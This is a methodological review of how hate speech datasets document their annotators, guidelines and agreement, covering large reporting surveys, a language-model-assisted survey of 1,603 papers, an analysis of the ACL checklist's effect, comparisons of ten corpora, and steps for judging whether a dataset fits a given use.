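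The papers for 69 datasets did not report any quality checks or were unclear about them. Among the rest, the most common check was a meeting to discuss annotations, which teams held for 24 datasets, though only ten papers reported refining the guidelines as a result. Teams gave annotators some initial training for 13 datasets, tested annotators for 12, and had outside experts check a sample of the labels for ten.

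Definitions were easier to find. Papers gave their own definition for 41 datasets, borrowed one for 71 and gave none for 23. A borrowed definition can work well, but readers need to know whether annotators saw it or it appeared only in the paper's introduction.

Rizwan, Yimam and colleagues (2025), in *HATEPRISM*, asked 34 questions about each of 38 papers on datasets in 20 languages. They favoured highly cited papers, except in languages with few datasets, where they included most or all of the available papers. Of the papers surveyed, 58% specified annotators' language proficiency, 42% described a pilot round, 21% mentioned payment, 16% gave annotators' race and 3% (one paper) gave their religion. Two thirds clearly defined hate speech. Only one paper recommended how others should use its data, so readers of the other 37 have to judge a dataset's suitability from the paper's account of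 how it was made.

These results mostly describe older datasets, since 29 of the 38 papers appeared before 2022, when the ACL conferences introduced their checklist. But many people still use these datasets because they are well known, and later improvements in reporting don't apply to the papers that introduced them.

Yu and colleagues examined the largest number of datasets, 492 from 341 papers. Their coding scheme included the number of annotators, the guidelines and any incentives, but they mostly discuss results about the targets of hate. They also found that only 251 datasets (51%) were publicly available, and that 21 of these were inaccessible because of wrong or expired links. If a team keeps its guidelines and individual labels only with the data, readers lose access to those too when the link stops working.

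They also looked closely at 15 widely used English datasets. For seven, the paper's definition of hate named particular targets, but the labels did not record which target a post attacked. Users of such a dataset can't easily work out how many posts about a group had an annotator from that group, even if the paper describes the annotator pool well.

### How a language model read 1,603 papers

Kunilovskaya and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of papers from 2018 to 2025 for 34 terms such as "crowdsourcing" and "human evaluation". They then used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to check the full text of 1,995 papers for human annotation. It found annotation in 1,603 of them and filled in a form with 26 categories for each annotation task, 2,667 in total.

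To test the model, people filled in the same form for 72 tasks in 41 papers and settled their disagreements. This took an estimated €6,300 of staff time, while running the model on the full collection cost €8,300. Two people working separately gave the same answer 79.2% of the time (average alpha 0.585). The model matched the settled answers 79.9% of the time (0.606). Settled answers contain fewer mistakes than one person's, so the researchers also compared the model with the individual answers given before the discussions, which it matched 74.8% of the time (0.602).

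Reliability varied greatly between categories:

| Category | Two people agreed | Model matched settled answer | Alpha for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 97.2% | 96.9% | 0.87 |
| Age | 98.6% | 96.9% | 0.86 |
| Training | 83.1% | 87.5% | 0.69 |
| Compensation | 84.5% | 81.2% | 0.68 |
| Language proficiency | 77.5% | 84.4% | 0.64 |
| Guidelines released | 66.2% | 71.9% | 0.43 |
| Expertise | 52.1% | 53.1% | 0.40 |
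| Recruitment | 66.2% | 59.4% | 0.38 |

Recruitment has the lowest alpha in this table, but its overall reporting rate may still be right. Coders had to choose which kind of annotators took part, so a disagreement between "mixed" and "other" counts as an error even though both answers mean that the paper reported recruitment. Disagreement about guidelines is more of a problem because the only choices are yes and no.

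Very small percentages also need care. An error rate of 3% would affect about 80 of the 2,667 tasks, and the model found only 144 that reported age. People and the model agreed perfectly on political orientation, but none of the test papers reported it, so the test can't show how well the model recognises reports of annotators' politics.

### What annotation papers report

Across all years, papers reported recruitment for 90.4% of tasks, but language proficiency for only 24.0% and training for 18.7%. They released guidelines for 34.1%. Comparing the four years before the ACL checklist with the four years from its introduction gives a more detailed picture:

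| Detail reported | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | 86.9% | 91.7% |
| Number of annotators | 49.5% | 68.4% |
| Annotators per item | 68.9% | 63.2% |
| Training | 12.9% | 21.0% |
| Language proficiency | 17.6% | 26.2% |
| Guidelines released | 20.1% | 39.8% |
| Any mention of paying annotators | 28.5% | 48.0% |
| Amount of pay | 18.1% | 31.8% |
| Education | 22.2% | 47.0% |
| Country of residence | 11.9% | 14.7% |
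| Gender | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Age | 0.8% | 7.3% |
| Country of origin | 0.5% | 2.9% |
| Political orientation | 0.1% | 0.7% |

Over time, papers reported most details about their annotators more often, but reported the number of annotators per item less often. This omission is a serious problem for anyone using aggregated labels, because a majority vote among three annotators is very different evidence from a majority vote among nine.

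The figures for education are misleading. The model was told to record education as reported whenever a paper's annotators had a high level of expertise, even if the paper didn't give their qualifications. If the model always followed this rule, the rule accounts for 147 of the 170 tasks recorded as reporting education before 2022 and 708 of the 894 since. Among tasks the rule didn't cover, reporting rose from about 4% to 16%. Much of the apparent improvement therefore reflects greater use of experts rather than fuller descriptions of annotators.

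Reports of screening became more common relative to the number of crowdsourced tasks, even though the share of all tasks with screened crowdworkers fell from 24.3% to 17.9%. This is because the share of tasks that used only crowdworkers fell more steeply, from 46.7% to 25.0%.

These rates can't be generalized to all papers, because they come from papers that mention annotation in the title or abstract, which may describe it more fully than others. Hate speech dataset papers may report somewhat more than the averages suggest, because about half of the tasks involved judging a model's output, and papers reported less about those than about tasks for building a dataset.

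### The reporting score

To follow reporting over time, Kunilovskaya and colleagues gave each task a score between 0 and 1:

score = number of applicable details reported / number of details that apply

Ten details apply to every task: recruitment, training, expertise, language proficiency, education, the number of annotators, the number of items, compensation, access to the guidelines, and any later filtering of labels. Six others apply only in some cases. For example, agreement applies only when items have more than one annotator, and crowdworker screening only when there were crowdworkers. For subjective tasks, the score also includes the five background characteristics from the researchers' recommendations, which are age, gender, country of residence, country of origin, and politics.

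By these rules, the entries for the invented dataset cover 17 of 20 applicable details, a score of 0.85. The missing details are education, country of origin and politics. The score would be the same if the team had not reported how many annotators belonged to the targeted minority, because group membership isn't on the list. All details have equal weight, and "annotators were paid" counts as much as an hourly rate. The score is useful for comparing thousands of tasks but is a poor measure of whether one hate speech dataset suits a particular purpose.

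Papers on subjective language did not score consistently better than other papers. This category combines hate speech with sentiment, humour and bias, so there is no separate result for hate speech. Papers in the category mentioned annotators' language background slightly more often, and training was slightly more common (20%, against 18% in the full dataset). Among crowdsourced tasks on subjective language, 72% had some filtering or validation of labels, compared with 62.5% for other subjects. But papers on subjective language more often failed to report expertise.

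The five additional details may partly explain the unimpressive scores. Suppose a translation paper and a hate speech paper each report eight of the 14 details expected of both. The translation paper scores 8 out of 14, or 0.57. If the hate speech paper reports none of the five additional details, it scores 8 out of 19, or 0.42. Demanding more from hate speech papers is reasonable, but the scores don't show that their authors are less careful.

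### Did the ACL checklist improve reporting?

Guidelines were available for 20.1% of tasks before 2022 and 39.8% from then on. Comparing these averages can't show whether the ACL checklist, which asks for the full instructions, caused the increase, because the share may already have been rising. If it had risen by five percentage points every year from 2018 to 2025, with the same number of tasks each year, the average for the last four years would be 20 points higher than for the first four, even if the checklist had no effect.

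Kunilovskaya and colleagues therefore used an interrupted time series, which fits a line to the scores and lets it change in 2022:

score = a + bt + cP + d(t × P)

The variable t is the number of years from 2022 (negative for earlier years), and P is 0 before 2022 and 1 from then on. The coefficient b is the yearly rise before the checklist, c is the jump in 2022, and d is the change in the yearly rise. If the checklist worked immediately, c would be large and positive; if it worked gradually, d would be positive.

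Scores rose steadily from 2018 to 2021. The fitted line shows a modest jump in 2022 and a slower rise afterwards, but the researchers found no evidence of a substantial immediate improvement. ACL and especially NAACL started well below EMNLP but had nearly caught up by 2022, and all three then levelled off. The checklist may have helped standardise reporting, as the researchers suggest, but the three conferences were converging before it existed.

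These results don't show that the checklist failed or slowed progress. All three conferences adopted it at around the same time, so there is no comparison group. The prediction of what would have happened without it extends a trend from only four years, and a score with a maximum of 1 can't keep rising in a straight line. The start date is also approximate, because the conferences introduced the checklist on different schedules and some authors may have changed their habits early in response to the 2021 NeurIPS checklist it drew on.

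Papers that used people to judge model output also became much more common after 2022, and they tend to report less. This can't be the whole explanation, because scores for dataset-building tasks levelled off at about the same time. Other changes, such as the move from crowdworkers to experts and students, could also have affected the scores.

If the checklist affected reporting, the details it asks for should have increased more than the details it doesn't. Between the two periods, the release of guidelines and mentions of paying annotators, both on the checklist, each rose by about 20 percentage points. Reporting of training and language proficiency, which the annotator section doesn't specifically ask for, rose by eight or nine points. But reporting of the number of annotators, which isn't on the checklist either, rose by 19 points. Reporting of gender and age, which authors could reasonably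 give in answer to the demographic question, rose by only about seven points each, from almost nothing. The evidence is consistent with a small effect on some details, but it can't establish one.

A better test would have had some randomly chosen authors complete the checklist a year before the others. It is too late to do this with the original checklist. The analysis did not test the effect of a separate change, publishing authors' answers alongside their papers.

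### What the surveys count as reported

The same detail can have very different reporting rates in different surveys:

| Detail | 135 hate speech datasets | 2,667 annotation tasks | 38 hate speech papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 24% | 24% | 58% |
| Gender | 24% | 6% | Not given |
| Education | 13% | 40% | Not given |
| Training | 10% | 19% | Not given |
| Payment | Not given | 42% | 21% |

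Some of these differences come from which datasets each survey sampled. Rizwan and colleagues deliberately included many languages, and teams working in a less common language may be more likely to mention that their annotators speak it. It is also plausible that papers report gender more often for hate speech datasets than for annotation tasks in general, because annotators' backgrounds are more relevant to hate speech than to grammar, for example.

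Other differences come from the counting rules. For the annotation tasks, a paper had to give figures for age or gender, while education could be inferred from expertise. The model could also record annotators as native speakers if their ethnicity matched the language of the task, even if the paper didn't report their proficiency. Residence could be inferred from employment at an American university.

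Even within one survey, the rules for accepting a link to annotation guidelines were inconsistent. People filling in the form were supposed to accept a link only if it worked, but the model was supposed to accept one that might be broken. The stricter rule is more useful to readers who want to see the guidelines.

The share of tasks counted as reporting compensation depends on how unpaid work is treated. For 42% of tasks, papers mentioned paying annotators. The model recorded another 13% as unpaid, and counting these as reporting compensation raised the total to 56%. The model could choose "unpaid" just because the authors had labelled the data themselves, even if the paper didn't mention pay.

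### Missing reports and missing practice

All these surveys rely on published papers, so they measure what teams reported rather than what they did. Some details always exist, such as the number of annotators and their ages and native languages, so a paper that omits them is incomplete, though the team may have had a good reason to leave them out, such as protecting a small group of annotators.

A paper may not mention training, ethics review or adjudication because the team did not do them. Wang and colleagues found 14 papers that disclosed approval or exemption by an ethics board and another 27 that discussed ethics without saying whether a board had reviewed the project. They caution that the other teams may still have had a review or taken ethical precautions. Kunilovskaya and colleagues likewise treat missing information as a lack of transparency, not as evidence that a practice was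 absent.

Rizwan and colleagues label their payment result "paid annotation: 21%", but the figure is the share of papers that mentioned a payment or reward. Readers of the other papers, about four fifths of the total, can't tell whether the annotators were paid.

A reported practice may also be a poor one. Surveys count a paper that describes ten minutes of training the same as one that describes two weeks, and they count a vague two-page set of guidelines as released if it is in the appendix. Researchers could learn more by asking a sample of teams what they did and comparing the answers with the papers. This would show, for example, whether the 81% of tasks with no reported training mostly used untrained annotators or whether the training was mostly left out of the papers for lack of space.

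The counting rules can also hide good reporting. In the form that Kunilovskaya and colleagues used, a paper that states "annotators received no training" gets the same "No" as a paper that never mentions training, even though only the first tells readers whether annotators were trained. Future surveys should record each step as done, not done or not stated. Dataset teams can make that possible by stating which important steps they skipped, even though doing so currently earns them no credit.

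## Comparing the documentation of individual corpora

Surveys show how often papers report a detail, but someone choosing a dataset needs to know what its creators reported. The two tables below cover the same questions for each of ten corpora.

Three of the ten are early datasets of tweets. Waseem and Hovy labelled theirs themselves, according to Waseem's follow-up study. Workers on the platform CrowdFlower labelled the datasets by Davidson and colleagues (2017) and Founta and colleagues (2018). Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers on both of these datasets and summarise them in an appendix to *HATECHECK*. A dash in the tables means that these later accounts don't cover the point, though the original papers may.

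HateCheck is a set of short texts that researchers wrote to expose specific weaknesses in classifiers. *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators* (Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider, 2024) introduces GAHD, a German dataset built around texts that a classifier gets wrong. *ParsHate* (Bokaei, Magdy and Webber, 2026) covers ten years of Persian tweets. The other four are *HateDay*, the video datasets *ImpliHateVid* and MexHat (Tlelo-Coyotecatl and Escalante), and the Twitter moderation study by Tonneau and colleagues.

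| Corpus | Items | Annotators | Labels per item | Recruitment and pay | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy, 2016 | Tweets | The two researchers, with one reviewer for posts marked hateful | – | Own work | – |
| Davidson, 2017 | 24,783 tweets | Crowdworkers | 3 for 92% of tweets, 4 to 9 for the rest | CrowdFlower; pay – | – |
| Founta, 2018 | 99,996 tweets | Crowdworkers | 5 | CrowdFlower; pay – | – |
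| HateCheck, 2020 | 3,901 test cases | 10 | 5 | Route not given; £16 an hour | Briefing, then 100 cases with feedback |
| GAHD, 2024 | 10,996 texts | 9, plus the lead author as expert | 1 or 2, plus expert checks | One university; over 30 Swiss francs an hour | 1.5-hour session, feedback between rounds |
| HateDay, 2024 | 240,000 tweets | 3 for each of 12 samples | 3 | Email; $5 to $24 an hour | Rounds of 100 posts until alpha reached 0.7 |
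| ImpliHateVid, 2025 | 2,009 videos | 4 | Not given | Student volunteers; 150 hours of free computing | 50 videos with feedback |
| ParsHate, 2026 | 10,000 tweets | 3 | 3 | Route not given; fixed rate of unknown size | Pilot of 250 tweets |
| MexHat, 2026 | 1,378 video clips | 16 | 2 | Neither given | None described |
| Twitter moderation study, 2026 | 540,000 tweets | 3 for each of 12 samples | 3 | Targeted outreach; $5 to $24 an hour | Mentioned without details |

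In the second table, "not mentioned" means the paper doesn't say whether the released files include individual labels. The files may still include them, so they are worth checking.

| Corpus | Guidelines | Demographics | Individual labels | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy, 2016 | – | – | – | Kappa 0.14 with later annotators |
| Davidson, 2017 | Definition | – | – | "CrowdFlower score" of 92% |
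| Founta, 2018 | Definition | – | – | Four of five agreed on 55.9% of tweets |
| HateCheck, 2020 | Definition | Detailed, including ethnicity and experience of abuse | Annotations released | Kappa 0.93 |
| GAHD, 2024 | Summary | Gender, age, language, education | Not mentioned | Kappa 0.83 to 0.99, for a third of the texts |
| HateDay, 2024 | Online | Gender, age, nationality, education, for each sample | Not mentioned | All three agreed on 93.4% of tweets |
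| ImpliHateVid, 2025 | Definition | Subject and level of study | Not mentioned | None |
| ParsHate, 2026 | Promised with the data | Gender, age, language, education, time in Iran | Not mentioned | Kappa 0.69 |
| MexHat, 2026 | Simplified scheme | Chart of gender, age, subject, LGBTQ+ identity | Not mentioned | Kappa 0.42 |
| Twitter moderation study, 2026 | Full codebook | Broad ranges | Annotations released, form unclear | Kappa 0.50 |

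A dataset's date is a poor guide to how well it is documented. HateCheck documents its annotators more fully than ImpliHateVid or MexHat, which are at least five years newer. Its data statement even reports that all ten annotators had seen other people receive online abuse and that eight had received it themselves.

Even this record is incomplete on group membership. HateCheck covers hate against women, Black people, immigrants, Muslims, and trans, gay and disabled people. The paper reports that seven annotators were women, and that seven were White, two Middle Eastern and one of mixed ethnicity, but not whether any was trans, gay, disabled or Muslim. The researchers also asked people they knew in the relevant groups whether the test cases for reclaimed slurs were realistic. These people approved all the cases, but the paper doesn't report how many of them there were.

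The Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which is not in the tables, includes individual labels along with annotator characteristics. Several of the studies described earlier depended on these data.

### Why the figures are hard to compare

The Twitter moderation study had 36 annotators, but the same three people labelled all 45,000 tweets in each sample. One strict annotator could therefore influence every label for a language. In HateDay, which has the same arrangement, all three annotators for Spanish came from Mexico and all three for Arabic were men.

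Agreement figures differ even more in what they measure. HateCheck's kappa of 0.93 is high partly because the researchers wrote each test case to have one clear label. It shows that they succeeded, but it is weak evidence of how much the same annotators would agree on real posts.

GAHD's figures have a similar explanation, since its annotators wrote many of the texts themselves and were told to avoid borderline cases. The figures also leave out about two thirds of the dataset, 7,223 translated English examples and German newspaper sentences that were each labelled by one annotator. In the newspaper round, an expert reviewed the 87 sentences marked as hateful and disagreed with 40 of the labels, all from one annotator. The paper reports no similar check of the 3,140 sentences marked as not hateful, although newspapers probably print little hate speech.

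HateDay reports unanimous labels for 93.4% of its tweets, and the Twitter moderation study reports a kappa of 0.50. These figures could reflect the same level of chance-corrected agreement, even though the first looks much higher. Two of the three HateDay annotators agreed on a further 6.4% of tweets, so pairwise agreement was about 0.955. If about 95% of the labels were "neutral", chance agreement would be 0.91 and kappa would be 0.50.

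Davidson's "CrowdFlower score" can't be compared with the other corpora's agreement scores without knowing its formula. Also, because 77% of the tweets in that dataset are labelled "offensive", a high overall score is weak evidence that annotators agreed on the 5.8% labelled hateful.

The two Twitter projects also show how the definition of hate speech affects its measured prevalence. Both drew their tweets from the same day in September 2022, but HateDay found that 0.7% were hateful on average, and the later study found 0.29%. HateDay counts attacks on political groups, which make up as much as 66% of the hate in its German sample, while the later study follows Twitter's policy, which doesn't protect political groups. The definition may not explain the whole gap, because the averages cover different samples and the later study's first author also corrected labels.

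Both papers give the same Hugging Face address for their annotations, so anyone who downloads HateDay should check which version they have, for example by looking at how it labels attacks on political parties. Two studies could both name HateDay as their test data but use different definitions of hate. *In Data We Trust* (Madukwe, Gao and Xue, 2020) warned that differences in preprocessing and release format make it hard to compare studies fairly.

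### A procedure for judging a dataset

A prospective user can work through these steps:

1. Write down the intended use, including whose rule or opinion the labels should represent.
2. Compare the dataset's definition with that use, and then with the labelled examples in the paper.
3. Check whether the annotators knew the language and references in the posts, and whether any belonged to the main targeted groups.
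4. Find out what the annotators saw and what training they had.
5. Work out how many people labelled each item and who settled disagreements.
6. List what is missing, and decide which missing details could change the decision to use the dataset.

The examples in the second step are easy to skip, but they can reveal a rule that the definition leaves out. The last step saves effort because a user rarely needs every missing detail. The four cases below apply the procedure to different uses.

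### ParsHate for moderating a platform

ParsHate looks promising for a platform that wants to train a Persian classifier to enforce its ban on attacks on people because of their religion, ethnicity, nationality, gender, sexual orientation or disability. Its three annotators are native speakers who lived in Iran for more than twenty years. They followed about five pages of guidelines, and their disagreements were settled by majority vote or discussion.

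The main problem is the definition of hate speech, in which Bokaei and colleagues also include hostility towards political groups and occupations. About 76% of their hateful tweets have political targets. Without the political and occupational categories, about 620 of roughly 3,100 hateful tweets remain, including about 60 on gender. One tweet labelled hateful mourns Mahsa Amini, whose case became a focus of protest in Iran in 2022, and calls those responsible "bastards". A classifier trained on all the labels could learn to remove protest against a government.

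The target labels also need checking. The paper's examples include an attack on gay people with the target labelled "Ethnicity", so a user studying homophobia would have to search the text instead of relying on the categories.

The annotators' political views would be relevant, but the paper doesn't give them. Publishing the politics of three people with close ties to Iran could put them at risk, so it would be safer to ask the authors how often each annotator marked attacks on the government, and attacks on its opponents, as hateful.

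The platform could supplement its own data with the 620 or so remaining tweets, but it shouldn't train on ParsHate as released. The same dataset would be a good choice for a researcher studying political hostility in Persian.

### HateDay for testing classifiers on anti-Muslim hate in India

An organisation that wants to know how well classifiers detect anti-Muslim hate in India has good reasons to choose HateDay. Its Indian sample contains 20,000 randomly selected tweets, so it is closer to the actual content on a platform than a collection based on slurs. The guidelines are public. In the later Twitter study, agreement on Indian tweets was 0.63, among the highest of the 12 samples.

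Only about 140 tweets are relevant, since the paper reports that 1.7% of the Indian tweets are hateful and that 41% of that hate concerns religion, mostly Islam. The paper also mentions 430 hateful Indian tweets, which would raise the number to about 175, so anyone using the dataset would need to count them. If a classifier detected half of 140 tweets, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate would run from about 42% to 58%.

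The annotators were two men and one woman, all Indian citizens under 30. The paper doesn't give their religion, caste or region, or the Indian languages they know. Religion matters a great deal because the same three people labelled every tweet, so either every post about Muslims had a Muslim annotator or none did.

The organisation can use HateDay to compare classifiers under the published guidelines, but it can't claim that the results show what Indian Muslims consider hateful. It could ask the researchers whether any of the three annotators was Muslim, but they may reasonably refuse to answer, since the answer could reveal an individual's religion. In that case, it could ask several Muslim annotators to relabel the tweets about religion, along with a sample of tweets that mention Muslims and are labelled non-hateful.

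### ImpliHateVid for testing video moderation

Poor documentation of annotators makes it much harder for a company to test whether its software can detect implicit hate in videos. Implicit hate relies on hints and coded language, so the quality of the labels depends on how well the annotators understand such language. The ImpliHateVid preprint describes its annotators as four computer science students but doesn't give their countries, ages, languages or relation to the targeted groups. It also doesn't say how many of them labelled each video, how much they agreed or how the team settled disagreements.

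The paper's definition lists race, religion, disability, sexual orientation and several other characteristics, but not politics. Yet its example of implicit hate is a video claiming that liberals "get away with political violence". Either the annotators used a broader rule than the published one, or the video also attacks a listed group in a way the example doesn't show. The codebook might explain this, but it isn't included in the preprint.

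The annotators were trained, limited to 20 videos a day and advised to take breaks. These measures protect their welfare and may reduce careless mistakes, but they don't show whether the final labels are right.

The company shouldn't use the existing labels to decide whether its software is good enough. If the software's output differed from 20% of the labels, the company couldn't tell whether the software or the labels were wrong. The videos could still be useful for new annotation. Before paying for that, the company should check the published version and the repository, then ask the authors for the codebook, the number of labels per video and the annotator agreement measured before any discussion.

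### Founta's tweets as a starting point

Missing information matters less if a team only needs a rough classifier to find posts for its own annotators. Goldzycher and colleagues similarly trained a first classifier on existing German data, then asked their annotators to write texts that it would misclassify. These texts received new labels, so mistakes in the old labels could affect which texts the annotators wrote but couldn't pass directly into the new dataset, GAHD.

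A team could train a classifier on Founta's 99,996 tweets and use it to choose posts for new annotators without knowing who the original crowdworkers were, but it would need to check whether the classifier misses hate against some groups. When Röttger and colleagues used HateCheck to test a classifier trained on this dataset, it got only 37% of the cases about disabled people right, compared with 74% of the equivalent cases about gay people. If such a classifier chose all the posts, the new annotators would see too little hate against disabled people. Adding randomly chosen posts, and posts found by searching for neglected groups, would help.

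The same team shouldn't use the crowdworkers' labels as its final test. For that, the missing demographics, training and guidelines matter again.

### What to do when information is missing

The cheapest remedy is to write to the authors. A few precise questions will probably get further than a request for more information about the annotation. For most hate speech datasets, the most useful ones are:

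- Can you share each annotator's label for each item, with names removed?
- What instructions and examples did the annotators see?
- How many annotators belonged to the groups that the posts attack? A total is enough.
- Who settled disagreements, and how many labels changed?

The first question is especially important for MexHat because two people labelled each clip and the team kept the more severe label when they disagreed. They disagreed on about 34% of the clips, so some of the 202 hateful ones may have been labelled hateful by only one person. With the individual labels, a user could find these clips and have someone else review them.

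Researchers can also get data by writing to authors, though this doesn't always work. Founta's team had released tweet IDs, but gave the HateCheck researchers the full text. The HateDay team couldn't retrieve two Indian datasets, so it left them out of its comparison.

If the authors can't help, the user can relabel a sample with annotators whose background and instructions are known. Waseem's follow-up study, described earlier, shows how much this can reveal.

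The sample should contain enough items from each category. Only 5% of Founta's tweets have a hateful label, so a random sample of 400 would include about 20 of them. A sample of 200 tweets labeled hateful and 200 labeled non-hateful would be better. Suppose the new annotators reject 60 of the 200 hateful labels and find four hateful tweets among the other 200. In the whole dataset, about 3,480 of the 4,965 hateful labels would then be right, and about 1,900 hateful tweets would have a non-hateful label, so about 65% of all hateful tweets would have the correct label.

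This estimate is rough because it depends heavily on those four tweets. The 95% confidence interval for the number of missed hateful tweets runs from about 700 to 4,800. A user who cares about missed hate should therefore relabel many more of the non-hateful tweets. The new annotators should not see the old labels, and at least two should label each tweet so that the user can measure their agreement.

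A user who can't afford new labels can train a classifier on the dataset and look for patterns in its mistakes. Röttger and colleagues did this with BERT on the Davidson and Founta datasets and found large differences. Of 19 harmless uses of a reclaimed racial slur, the Davidson classifier labelled 17 correctly and the Founta classifier none. Of 15 harmless uses of "queer", the Davidson classifier labelled none correctly and the Founta classifier 11.

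The two classifiers had the same design, so the training data probably caused most of the difference. The test can't show whether the crowdworkers' judgements or the choice of tweets was responsible. Either way, a user knows which posts to relabel first. A good result is less informative because HateCheck covers only certain weaknesses.

The last remedy is to claim less. Researchers can safely say "The classifier matched 80% of the dataset's majority labels" even if they know little about the annotators, but "The classifier detects 80% of hate speech" also assumes that the labels are right and the posts are typical. Researchers using ParsHate could say that their results reflect the judgement of three women with graduate degrees. Those using MexHat could report results separately for clips on which both annotators agreed, if they can get the individual labels. When a missing detail would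 change the conclusion, researchers should name it in the main text.

### Labels made inside companies

These remedies work less well for labels that companies produce internally, because outsiders usually have neither the posts nor the names of anyone to ask. According to Tonneau and colleagues, platforms give only partial and sometimes misleading information about moderation. The earliest public figures they found for Twitter's moderators in each language come from a 2023 European transparency filing. Readers can't learn from a headcount how the company trained its moderators, which examples they worked from or how often they agreed.

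Commercial classifiers raise the same problem. Röttger and colleagues tested Google Jigsaw's Perspective in December 2020 and found that it was about 80% accurate for each of the seven targeted groups, but wrongly flagged 72% of the harmless uses of reclaimed slurs. Perspective has probably changed since then, but the test still illustrates the limits of testing a system from outside. It showed that Perspective treated many of these words as hateful in any context, but not whether annotators had labelled such posts as hateful, whether the guidelines had told them to, or whether the training data contained too few examples.

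A company buying a moderation system can ask the supplier the same questions it would ask about a public dataset, and make the answers a condition of the contract. If the supplier refuses, the buyer should test the system on its own posts, with labels from annotators it has recruited and can describe.
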